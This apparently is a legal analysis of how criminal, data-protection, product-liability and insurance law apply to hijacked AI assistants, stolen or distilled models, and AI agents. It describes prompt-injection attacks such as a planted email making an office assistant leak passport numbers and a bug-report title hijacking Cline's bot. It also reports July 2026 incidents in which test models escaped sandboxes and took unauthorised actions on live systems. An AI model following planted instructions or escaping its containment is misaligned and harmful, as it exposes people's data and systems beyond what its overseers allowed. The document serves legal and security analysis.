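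A tester's position is harder to defend when the model was deliberately connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes its own three incidents from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. The institute had intentionally given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions on live systems. A tester who gives a model such access can more easily foresee contact with real computers, though foreseeing a break-in is not the same as intending one.

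Hugging Face could easily show $5,000 of loss. But a victim can sue only over a violation of the Act, so it has to prove the same intent that a prosecutor would, though to a lower standard of proof. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, with the risks they considered, as a defence against a charge of recklessness. But such a record would hurt a company that wrote down a risk and went ahead without sensible precautions.

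### An order to enforce existing law

Section 4 of President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the CFAA and the identity-fraud and wire-fraud laws against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. That includes people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. The order doesn't close any of the gaps described above.

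The order creates no offence, and a president couldn't create one by order. It applies only where access is already illegal, so it doesn't help decide whether planting text is a crime. Cohen and colleagues overstate its effect when they suggest that companies may now face liability that did not exist a few months earlier. The order may make a prosecution more likely, but the prosecutor still has to prove every element of the existing offence.

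### Stolen models and copied answers

Someone who breaks into a server and takes the model weights commits the access offence. If the thief is an employee with permission to open the file, trade-secret law fits better. Prosecutors used it to convict Linwei Ding, who copied Google's designs from systems he was entitled to use. Distillation is much harder to bring under these laws, because a rival who distils a model obtains only answers that the developer sells.

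| Law | Copied weights | Answers collected to train a rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CFAA access offence | Strong if the thief broke in | Weak against a customer in good standing, stronger after a ban |
| Trade-secret law | Strong if the developer guarded the file | Weak for ordinary answers, stronger for hidden reasoning |
| Copyright | Uncertain | Weak |
| Contract | Strong against an employee who promised secrecy | Strong against the customer, useless against anyone who made no agreement |

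The Amazon ruling distinguished *Power Ventures* but did not overturn it, so a ban still matters. If a developer cancels a company's accounts and tells it to stop, and the company comes back under false names, it does so without permission. Anthropic describes much the same conduct in its account of the Alibaba campaign. But many of the alleged distillers went through resellers, and after the Amazon case they could argue that only the reseller accessed Claude. The false names and stolen payment cards may be easier to prosecute as fraud.

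Trade-secret law protects valuable information only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and it generally allows people to learn from studying a product they bought lawfully. A developer can hardly argue that answers sent to millions of customers are secret. Anthropic would have a much stronger claim against someone who defeats the controls that protect Claude's hidden reasoning.

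Copyright protects the way a programmer wrote some code, but not what the code does. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* points out that a reconstructed model may do the same job as the original with entirely different code, and so not infringe copyright. The paper was responding to a company that had played down model stealing by arguing that intellectual-property law forbids it. A model's answers are also unlikely to qualify for copyright, because US law requires a human author. Whether copyright covers training data recovered from a model depends on the kind of data. It can cover photographs and recordings but not plain facts, however much they cost to collect.

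The developer's remaining claim is for breach of contract, which doesn't require proving a break-in. Terms of use that forbid training a competing model bind the customer who accepted them, but not a stranger who later downloads the resulting model. If the customer was a shell company or used a false name, there may be nobody worth suing, and a US judgment may be hard to collect from a competing developer in China.

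### Britain and Australia

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 looks better suited to planted instructions than US law does. A person commits the British offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure unauthorised access to data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. They need not enter the computer themselves. The sender of an EchoLeak email causes the assistant to search and write, intends to obtain the firm's data, and knows that the firm hasn't agreed. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 also covers false statements made to a machine with no human involved, which would help against someone who tricks an automated payment system.

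Australia's Criminal Code is similarly broad. A person causes unauthorised access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, and a planted instruction would seem to do that. The main offence covers only data protected by some form of access control, as the firm's client folders are. As in *Van Buren*, an improper purpose alone doesn't make access unauthorised.

These interpretations rest on the statutes' wording, and a court might still find that the assistant's permission to read the files protects the attacker. Neither wording covers a laboratory whose model escapes, because both require the person to intend the access. British and Australian prosecutors also face the same practical difficulty as American ones if the email came from a rented server abroad and its sender used a false name.

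## Meeting security duties, reporting a break-in and deciding who pays

Prosecutors may never find the person who planted the email, but they can easily identify the firm, its vendor and the model's developer. Lawmakers have therefore required these parties to secure what they make or run, report break-ins quickly and sometimes pay for the harm. Many of these duties are new, and several have not yet taken effect.

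| Rule | Who must act | Main duty | Status on 5 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | Resist attacks, including poisoning and adversarial examples | Pending until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Test, reduce risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
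| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Makers of software and connected devices | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents | In force since 11 September 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | The same makers | Design securely and supply updates | Pending until 11 December 2027 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Anyone who handles personal data | Protect it and report breaches | In force since 2018 |
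| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Publish safety plans, report critical incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Much the same, with faster reporting | Pending until 1 January 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | Compensate people harmed by defects | Pending until 9 December 2026 |

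### What the AI Act asks of makers

Article 15 covers only "high-risk" systems. These either do a job listed in the Act, such as ranking job applicants, or serve as a safety part in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The office assistant isn't high-risk when it summarises mail. If the firm started using it to rank applicants, it would probably become high-risk, and the firm could take on the maker's duties because it changed the product's purpose.

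Article 15 mostly does not apply to driverless cars, because the Act leaves vehicles to their own safety laws, which are meant to include similar requirements later. Carmakers already have to follow a separate United Nations regulation on cybersecurity.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It lists data poisoning, poisoned components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't list prompt injection, but it describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err, and planted instructions fit that description fairly well.

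It is harder to tell how much resistance is enough. The article requires an "appropriate" level of security but gives no number, so a maker whose assistant resists 99% of attacks can't tell from the text whether it complies. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55, and hope that technical standards will connect the legal terms to what researchers can measure.

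Those standards are late, which is one reason the high-risk rules were delayed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The regulation also cites slow progress in setting up national authorities.

A maker that sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can also keep selling that system afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This could discourage security improvements, because a change such as splitting one model into a planner and a separate reader might count as significant. Few AI products stay unchanged for long, though, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

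The delay didn't affect Article 55, as the law firm Steptoe confirms. That article applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must test their models against attack, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act requires "adequate" protection but doesn't specify which of RAND's five security levels a developer must reach. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

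### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning most software and connected devices sold in the EU. It also covers a maker's own cloud service if the product needs it to work. An AI assistant with an app on employees' computers is therefore probably covered. One that exists only as a website may not be, though other EU cybersecurity law may apply to its vendor.

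Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix is available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the maker must also inform affected users. Severe incidents, such as a break-in at the maker that lets someone insert malicious code into the product, have the same first two deadlines, with a final report due a month later. These duties also cover older products. The Act's provisions on fines start only in December 2027, so a late report carries less risk until then.

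A flaw is "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Under this rule, Microsoft wouldn't have had to report EchoLeak, because it knew of no attack that used the flaw.

From 11 December 2027, makers must also sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and in a secure default configuration, and must supply security updates for a support period of normally at least five years. Read literally, the first requirement could rule out any assistant that reads strangers' email, since everyone in the field knows that its model can be tricked. A maker would reply that "exploitable" means exploitable under practical conditions, and that an injection which can't trigger a harmful action doesn't qualify. No court has considered the point, but the maker's reply would be much stronger for a product designed like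 CaMeL than for one that relies on the model's training.

A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements will count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. It will still have to meet the separate requirements on accuracy and robustness.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow the published framework.

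Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer might not have to report that a spy had copied a leading model. The July intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models probably didn't meet the definition either, since nobody was hurt and the models were being tested.

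New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law puts duties on the office firm or on a vendor that only builds products on someone else's model.

### The office assistant's breach, hour by hour

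Suppose the firm is in Ireland and failed to block outside images in the assistant's chat window. A planted email makes the assistant put the names and passport numbers of 60 clients into an image address. Four of the clients live in California.

| Time in January 2027 | Event | Deadline that follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 11, 9:10 | The chat window loads the image and sends out the data | None, because nobody knows |
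| Wednesday 13, 10:00 | An alarm flags the strange address, and the firm starts checking | None yet, if the firm checks promptly |
| Wednesday 13, 15:00 | The firm confirms that passport numbers left | Irish data protection regulator: Saturday 16, 15:00. Californian clients: 12 February |
| Thursday 14, 11:00 | The vendor confirms from the firm's logs that an attacker exploited its product | Early warning: Friday 15, 11:00. Fuller notice: Sunday 17, 11:00 |
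| Thursday 21 | The vendor releases a fix | Vendor's final report: 4 February |

The GDPR gives the firm 72 hours to report the breach, including the weekend. The period starts when the firm is reasonably certain that a breach has affected personal data. The firm can investigate briefly before then, but it can't postpone the deadline by declining to investigate. It can send an incomplete report and add details later. It must also tell clients without undue delay if the breach puts them at high risk. That is likely here because thieves can use passport numbers for identity fraud.

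If the vendor had noticed the leak first, it would have had to tell the firm without undue delay, because it handles the data on the firm's behalf. The firm should set a fixed number of hours in the contract, since the two sides could disagree about what counts as "undue delay". In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, so a firm should check the current rule when it writes its response plan.

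California's 30-day limit for telling residents about a breach covers specified kinds of personal data, including passport numbers, so a leaked contract with no such data might not qualify. A company listed on a US stock exchange also has four business days to disclose an incident after deciding it is material to investors. An energy or health company in the EU may have to send its own 24-hour warning under the NIS2 directive on essential services.

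The firm should often call its insurer first, even though no statute requires it. Many policies require prompt notice, and some pay only for investigators the insurer has approved.

### When the software was only misled

The assistant had permission to open the file, which might get the attacker acquitted in a criminal trial. That permission matters much less for reporting, because most reporting rules depend on what happened to the data, not how the attacker got it.

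The GDPR defines a breach as a failure of security that leads to, among other things, unauthorised disclosure of personal data. An employee who emails the payroll to the wrong person can cause a reportable breach without any hacking, and it is hard to distinguish that case from one where an AI assistant sends passport numbers to a stranger. California's rule depends on whether someone acquired the data without authorisation. The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw", which is broad enough to cover a model that behaves as its makers built it but is susceptible to planted text.

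The fact that the whole industry knows about prompt injection seems a weak reason for the vendor not to report, because the duty depends on whether someone has exploited the weakness, not on whether it is new. It is less clear whether the vendor must report again each time an attacker succeeds with different wording. No court seems to have ruled on these questions for prompt injection.

The AI Act's rule for high-risk systems is similarly broad. It defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, as quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). The word "incident" suggests that an event can count even if the system doesn't malfunction. The harms include death, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which could include privacy. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious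 incidents* (2024) gives the general deadline as 15 days after the maker becomes aware of the incident. In practice, this reporting can't begin until December 2027, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply before then.

Developers covered by Article 55 already have to report break-ins. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights.

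### The Commission's questions to Anthropic and OpenAI

The July intrusions gave the Commission an early chance to use its new powers. Both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

On 29 August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how customers use the models. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can itself evaluate a model.

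Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office judged them inadequate. The Commission asked whether the companies run models in environments the models can't break out of. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that it also wants to know how many incidents there were, whether any affected European organisations, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments. Each company received two requests, and the Commission had their replies by 24 November.

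On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as that month but might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that Anthropic or OpenAI broke the law.

### The argument over the research exemption

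Whether the AI Act covers these tests is disputed. Article 2(8), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Some lawyers conclude that the intrusions fall outside the Act because they happened during tests.

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gave a different reading. The official said the Commission won't apply the rules to the test itself, but the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official believes happened with Hugging Face.

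The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but calling an accidental escape a real-world test stretches the Act's definition. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory to gather data, and both companies had meant to keep their models inside a simulation. The exception therefore supports the official less than it may seem to.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because the risks that developers must assess include those from a model's development. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". Under the European Commission's *Recital 114*, developers should also evaluate a model before they first sell it. These passages would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. But recitals only explain a law and can't override its articles.

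Whether the Act applies may depend on which model escaped. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) notes that OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype that it used only internally. If a model was already on the European market, its developer can't easily call the test "prior to" its release. The prototype is a harder case. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that using a model inside the company can be enough to bring it under the Act, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that unreleased models are out of scope. But Apollo accepts that experiments are exempt if they take place before any deployment, including internal deployment. The Commission would therefore need to show that OpenAI had deployed the prototype internally and wasn't only testing it.

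The companies could also object to a fine because the July intrusions happened before the Commission could impose one. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the power to fine developers under it began on 2 August 2026. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that poor risk assessment had continued after that date.

### Who pays for the office firm's loss

The firm's main claim is against its vendor, because regulators' fines don't compensate the firm and suing is pointless if nobody can find the attacker. The firm's contract with the vendor usually limits that claim. Business software contracts commonly disclaim any promise that the product is secure, rule out claims for lost profits and cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees.

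Suppose the firm pays €25 a month for each of 200 employees, or €60,000 a year. The breach costs it €150,000 for lawyers and investigators, €50,000 for notifying and helping clients, €100,000 in compensation and €200,000 in lost business. A cap at one year's fees would limit the firm's claim to 12% of its €500,000 total loss. Large customers can negotiate a higher cap for data breaches, and small ones, who usually can't, can compare vendors' caps before buying.

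Clients can claim compensation from the office firm under the GDPR. In a December 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack doesn't prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation holding the data has to prove its measures were appropriate. The court also held that fear of the data being misused can count as harm. The firm's record of cutting the assistant's permissions would help its defence, though leaving outside images switched on long after EchoLeak had shown the danger would weaken it.

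### Europe's new product liability rules

The new Product Liability Directive, which each member state has to write into national law, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that a defective product caused their harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive counts software as a product, whether it comes on a device or as an online service, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

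A product can be defective because it has a security flaw or because it lacks an update that it needed to stay safe and that the maker could have supplied. If the maker broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm, the court presumes a defect unless the maker proves otherwise. A contract can't exclude liability for a defective product.

The maker also can't reduce what it owes because a hacker contributed to the harm. Suppose an attacker uses a laser to hide a pedestrian from a driverless car, and the car hits her. She can claim her full loss from the car's maker if she shows that the car was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The maker may then try to recover money from the attacker. The existence of a better lidar doesn't prove a defect by itself, but published demonstrations of the attack would make it hard for the maker to claim that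 nobody could have discovered the weakness.

The directive is much less useful against data theft. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. A family may have a claim if a hijacked home assistant deletes the only copies of its photographs. The directive doesn't cover the loss of privacy alone if the assistant sends them to a stranger, though data protection law may help. The office firm can't claim under the directive because it is a company and its data are professional. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025, so claims based on a maker's carelessness still depend on national law.

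### Negligence and known flaws in the United States

An American victim can sue for negligence by showing that someone owed a duty of reasonable care, failed to meet it and caused harm. In many states an "economic loss" rule blocks such claims when the harm is purely financial, with no injury or damaged property, as it is in most data breaches. In 2009 a federal appeals court applied the rule to a claim by banks that had lost money after thieves stole card numbers from the retailer TJX.

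Courts don't all apply the economic loss rule in the same way. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court let employees sue a hospital company over stolen personal data, because the company had a duty to protect the data it collected from them. Employees or clients may therefore have a better chance against the organisation that held their data than that organisation has against its software supplier, because it has a contract with the supplier.

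Gross negligence, or serious carelessness, can sometimes override a contract's cap on liability. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed the airline Delta to pursue a gross negligence claim against the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update had disabled Delta's computers in 2024. The ruling didn't decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, and the case involved no attacker, so it doesn't settle what a vendor owes for a prompt injection attack.

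The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that treats consumers unfairly or deceives them, even without a private lawsuit. In 2003 it settled a case against the clothing company Guess, whose website had been vulnerable to SQL injection since at least October 2000. In February 2002 a visitor used that flaw to read customers' credit card numbers, which Guess had told customers were always stored encrypted. The FTC alleged that the attack was well known and that Guess had failed to take reasonable precautions. The settlement required a security programme and regular outside audits but did not impose a fine.

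Prompt injection is now at least as well known as SQL injection was then. The comparison is weaker on remedies, because only SQL injection has a complete fix. A vendor is closer to Guess's position if it leaves out affordable protections, such as blocking images from unknown addresses, or advertises an assistant as immune to prompt injection. A vendor that describes the remaining risk honestly is much harder to accuse of deception.

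Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Alston & Bird see the law as part of a wider reluctance among lawmakers to let companies blame their AI systems, and stress that it doesn't change federal criminal law.

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California, AB 316 would bar OpenAI from arguing in its defence that its models acted on their own. Hugging Face would still have to prove carelessness and a loss that the law compensates. The office assistant's vendor might argue instead that a criminal misled the assistant. AB 316 doesn't clearly forbid that defence, but American courts often reject it when the crime was the very risk that the defendant should have taken reasonable care to prevent. No court appears to have decided how either argument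 applies to a hijacked agent.

### What cyber insurance covers

A cyber policy typically covers investigators, lawyers, notifying clients, claims against the firm and income lost while systems are down. It rarely covers business lost because customers no longer trust the firm. If the office firm's policy has a €25,000 deductible and excludes only the €200,000 lost from departing customers, the insurer pays €275,000 of the €500,000 and the firm bears €225,000. The insurer may then try to recover its payment from the vendor, up to the contract's cap.

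Many policies pay only after a "security failure" or "unauthorised access". An insurer could argue that misleading an AI assistant involves neither, as a defence lawyer might in a criminal trial. Some insurers have clarified their wording. In March 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition extended its definition of a security failure to include failures caused by AI. Later that year AXA XL offered cover for data poisoning to companies that build their own generative models. A buyer should ask for wording that expressly covers instructions planted in text the assistant reads.

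Other insurers are instead narrowing their cover, mainly in policies that were never meant for cyber risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude harm from generative AI in general liability policies by using standard clauses from the industry supplier Verisk. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. A firm's cyber policy could therefore cover a stolen file while none of its policies covers bad advice the hijacked assistant gave a client. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has also required its insurers to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies.

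Insurance policies often set a separate, much lower limit for fraudulent payments. If an AI assistant copies an attacker's bank account number into an invoice summary and an employee sends money to that account, the insurer may treat the loss as payment fraud. Some policies cover payment fraud only if someone posing as a supplier sent the employee a false instruction, but here the number came from the firm's own software.

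An insurer can also try to cancel a policy if the customer gave a wrong answer on the application form. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy because the customer had wrongly stated that it required a second proof of identity for logins, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. A firm that tells its insurer that a person approves everything its assistant sends should make sure that this includes the images its chat window loads.

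## Why the law trails the risk, and how to plan for the gap

Judges, regulators and insurers have had to deal with hijacked AI assistants using terms chosen with other events in mind, such as "access", "damage" and "security failure". People usually explain this by saying that law can't keep up with technology. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, objects that they rarely define what keeping up would mean. All conduct is subject to law, and killing someone with a new kind of machine is still murder. Likewise, using an AI agent to defraud someone in 2023 was already fraud.

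### Three threats and their dates

One way to test for a lag is to compare the date a threat appeared with the date lawmakers or appeal judges first dealt with it specifically. Each date below is the earliest good candidate, and several are debatable.

| Threat | First demonstration | First real harm | First specific law or appellate ruling | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial examples | 2013, on image-recognition models | No agreed case | EU AI Act, Article 15, signed June 2024 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
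| Prompt injection | 3 May 2022, in a private report to OpenAI | 17 February 2026, the altered Cline package (disputed) | Section 1512 of the US defence act, 18 December 2025 | At once, for the Defense Department only |
| Agents acting online | December 2021, when OpenAI described a model that browsed the web | By July 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face | *Amazon v. Perplexity*, 4 August 2026 | At once, in nine western US states |

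The May 2022 date comes from Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble, a security company, kept its report private until 22 September 2022.

The AI Incident Database records an attack on Cline, a coding agent whose developers used an AI bot to sort bug reports. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) describes how an attacker put an instruction in the title of a bug report and the bot followed it, which gave the attacker the token for publishing new versions of Cline. The attacker then published a version that also installed OpenClaw, a separate agent with full access to the computer. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times in eight hours.

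It's debatable whether this was a real attack. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) notes that OpenClaw isn't malware and that the evidence fits a security researcher's demonstration. But many programmers did get a powerful program they hadn't asked for, and most owners would call that harm.

The US statute is part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to adopt a security policy for AI. The policy must address threats including "adversarial prompt injection".

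Specific law came more than ten years after the first demonstration for adversarial examples, about three and a half years after it for prompt injection and nearly five years after it for agents. For prompt injection, the law still came before the first harm, because Congress passed section 1512 two months before the Cline attack.

The table shows when lawmakers first named a threat, which is a poor measure of when people got protection from it. Section 1512 covers the Defense Department's own systems, so the firm with the office assistant can't use it against anyone. The GDPR's duty to report a breach doesn't mention AI, but it has applied to prompt injection for as long as prompt injection has existed.

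The dates also depend on definitions. Spammers were disguising mail to fool trained filters in the early 2000s, so under a broad definition, adversarial examples caused harm years before the "first" demonstration. If California's AB 316 counts as a law about agents, the date in the last row moves from August to January 2026. The table covers three threats, chosen because lawyers argue about them, so it can't show whether delays are getting shorter or what causes them.

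### What causes the delay

The evidence that the law trails the risk is strongest for legal definitions that assume a human intruder. McCarthy quotes the Ninth Circuit as finding "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for an AI agent's actions. The court decided the Amazon case largely on which computer contacted Amazon. Wu (2026) argues in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that this test won't last, because agents are moving from customers' laptops to virtual computers on the agent makers' servers.

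In 1986, Congress had little reason to ask who "accesses" a website when a customer gives the order, a company's AI model chooses the steps, and software on a third machine sends the request. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, gives a similar example from medicine. The word "mother" in a custody rule was clear until in vitro fertilisation allowed one woman to supply the egg and another to give birth. Careful drafting can't prevent this kind of uncertainty, because drafters can only provide for cases they can imagine.

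The more popular explanation is that legislatures are slow. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) describes the "pacing problem" as the notion that innovation increasingly outpaces laws and regulations. The law professor Gary Marchant, who helped popularise the term, thinks legal oversight may even be slowing down. The US Congress fits the description well. Lawfare reports that most successful federal AI lawmaking since late 2022 has come through the annual defence act. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call it one of the few bills Congress must pass every year, and count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the latest one. Provisions in a defence act tend to bind the Defense Department, which helps explain why section 1512 does so little for anyone else.

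But other lawmakers have been quicker. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and California and New York passed laws on frontier models in 2025. The pacing problem therefore applies more to Congress than to lawmaking in general.

Judges have to wait until somebody brings them a dispute, but they can't then refuse to decide it just because the law is unclear. In 1955, an English court had to decide whether accepting a contract by telex was more like accepting it by phone or by letter. The wait for a case can be short. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and an appeals court ruled nine months later. Disputes between companies move quickly partly because each side knows whom to sue, while the victim of a planted email usually doesn't know who is responsible.

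A ruling can also leave the larger question open for years. In his comment on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman recalls that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against RMG, which made software that brokers used to buy up scarce tickets. Courts still disagree about whether the maker or the user of such software takes the legally significant action.

Lawmakers who act quickly risk acting too early. David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described this dilemma in 1980. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his view that at first "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control, and that by the time people know enough, control "has become costly and slow". According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, early knowledge is limited because young technologies are still changing and their effects become visible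 only when people use them widely.

Article 15 illustrates the early half of the dilemma. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed data poisoning and adversarial examples, which researchers already knew about. Preamble reported prompt injection a year later, and the final text still doesn't mention it. Connectors are an example of the late half, because the MCP standard left logins optional and requiring them now would mean changing thousands of servers.

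Some delays come after a law has passed. The EU postponed the start of Article 15 of the AI Act by a year or more, officially because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, had also published a letter asking for a two-year pause in the Act. This pressure may well have contributed, but the standards really were late, so the letter alone doesn't show that companies caused the postponement.

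Lawmakers may also not know about the harm. SC Media's *Hacking laws are a round hole for machine learning's square peg* covers a talk whose speakers had surveyed organisations about securing their machine-learning systems. Most replied by asking what it meant for such systems to be attacked. That survey is several years old and awareness has surely grown, but detection is still uneven. In the Cline case, a monitoring company flagged the altered package about 14 minutes after its release, but the attacker had taken the publishing token three weeks earlier. The amount of undetected harm is hard to estimate. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department, which might produce better figures for one large organisation.

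Existing laws achieve so little in large part because they are hard to enforce against attackers abroad, though this explains little about why legislators are slow. The main treaty on cybercrime, the Budapest Convention, helps its members obtain evidence from each other, but neither Russia nor China has joined. A better legal definition of "access" wouldn't solve this problem.

### No rule, an unclear rule and an unenforced rule

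People often say "the law is behind" about three situations that need different remedies: no rule prohibits the conduct, a rule exists but nobody is sure how to apply it, or the rule is clear but nobody manages to enforce it. The table sorts some problems from earlier sections into these three groups.

| Problem | Kind of gap | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model escapes a test and enters a stranger's server, though its developer tried to prevent this | Probably no rule, in US computer-crime law | The offences require intentional access |
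| A spy copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No reporting rule in California | Theft counts only if it leads to death or injury |
| The maker of a high-risk AI system leaves out known protections | No rule under Article 15 until December 2027 at the earliest, then an unclear one | The text requires an "appropriate" level of security |
| Planted text makes an assistant send client files to a stranger | Unclear rule | No US appeals court has decided who accesses the files |
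| Stickers make a car misread a road sign | Unclear rule on hacking, clear rule on defacing signs | The attacker sends nothing to the car |
| Thieves use stolen tokens to copy customer records, as in the Drift case | Clear rule, hard to enforce | Investigators have to find the thieves |
| A distiller opens accounts with false names and stolen cards | Clear rule against fraud, hard to enforce | The people responsible are often abroad |

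The Drift thieves broke the CFAA as it stands, so rewriting it would do nothing about them. The law also leaves unclear who accesses a file when a hijacked assistant opens it, and hiring more investigators wouldn't settle that question.

*Does Technology Require New Law?* (Friedman, 2001) lists three ways technology affects law, one of which is changing the cost of breaking and enforcing existing rules. AI agents have clearly made some break-ins cheaper. The sensible response to cheaper crime is usually more enforcement, and President Trump's June 2026 order to prioritise hacking and fraud cases takes that approach. The order might help with the last two problems in the table but not with the others.

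A single incident can involve more than one kind of gap. When the Irish firm's assistant leaked 60 clients' details, the firm had a clear duty to report the leak, but the attacker's liability in an American court would have been uncertain. The firm should therefore consider each rule separately, because unclear criminal law does not excuse missing the 72-hour reporting deadline.

### Reasons to leave the law alone

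Frank Easterbrook, a US appeals judge, made the best-known case against special laws for new technology in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996). He argued that law students would learn more from general courses on contracts and injuries than from a course on every case about horse sales, horse races and people kicked by horses. He thought the same was true of computer networks. He added that lawyers' beliefs about computers are likely to be false, and that his own knowledge would be out of date within five years.

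Easterbrook's argument has held up fairly well for AI. Fraud, trade-secret and data-protection laws all cover conduct that their drafters never saw. The argument works less well where an old rule depends on a single word, such as "access", that new technology has made ambiguous. But Easterbrook wanted lawmakers to clarify rules that networks had made unclear, and he favoured creating property rights in internet domain names. His essay therefore supports repairing particular statutes much better than it supports doing nothing.

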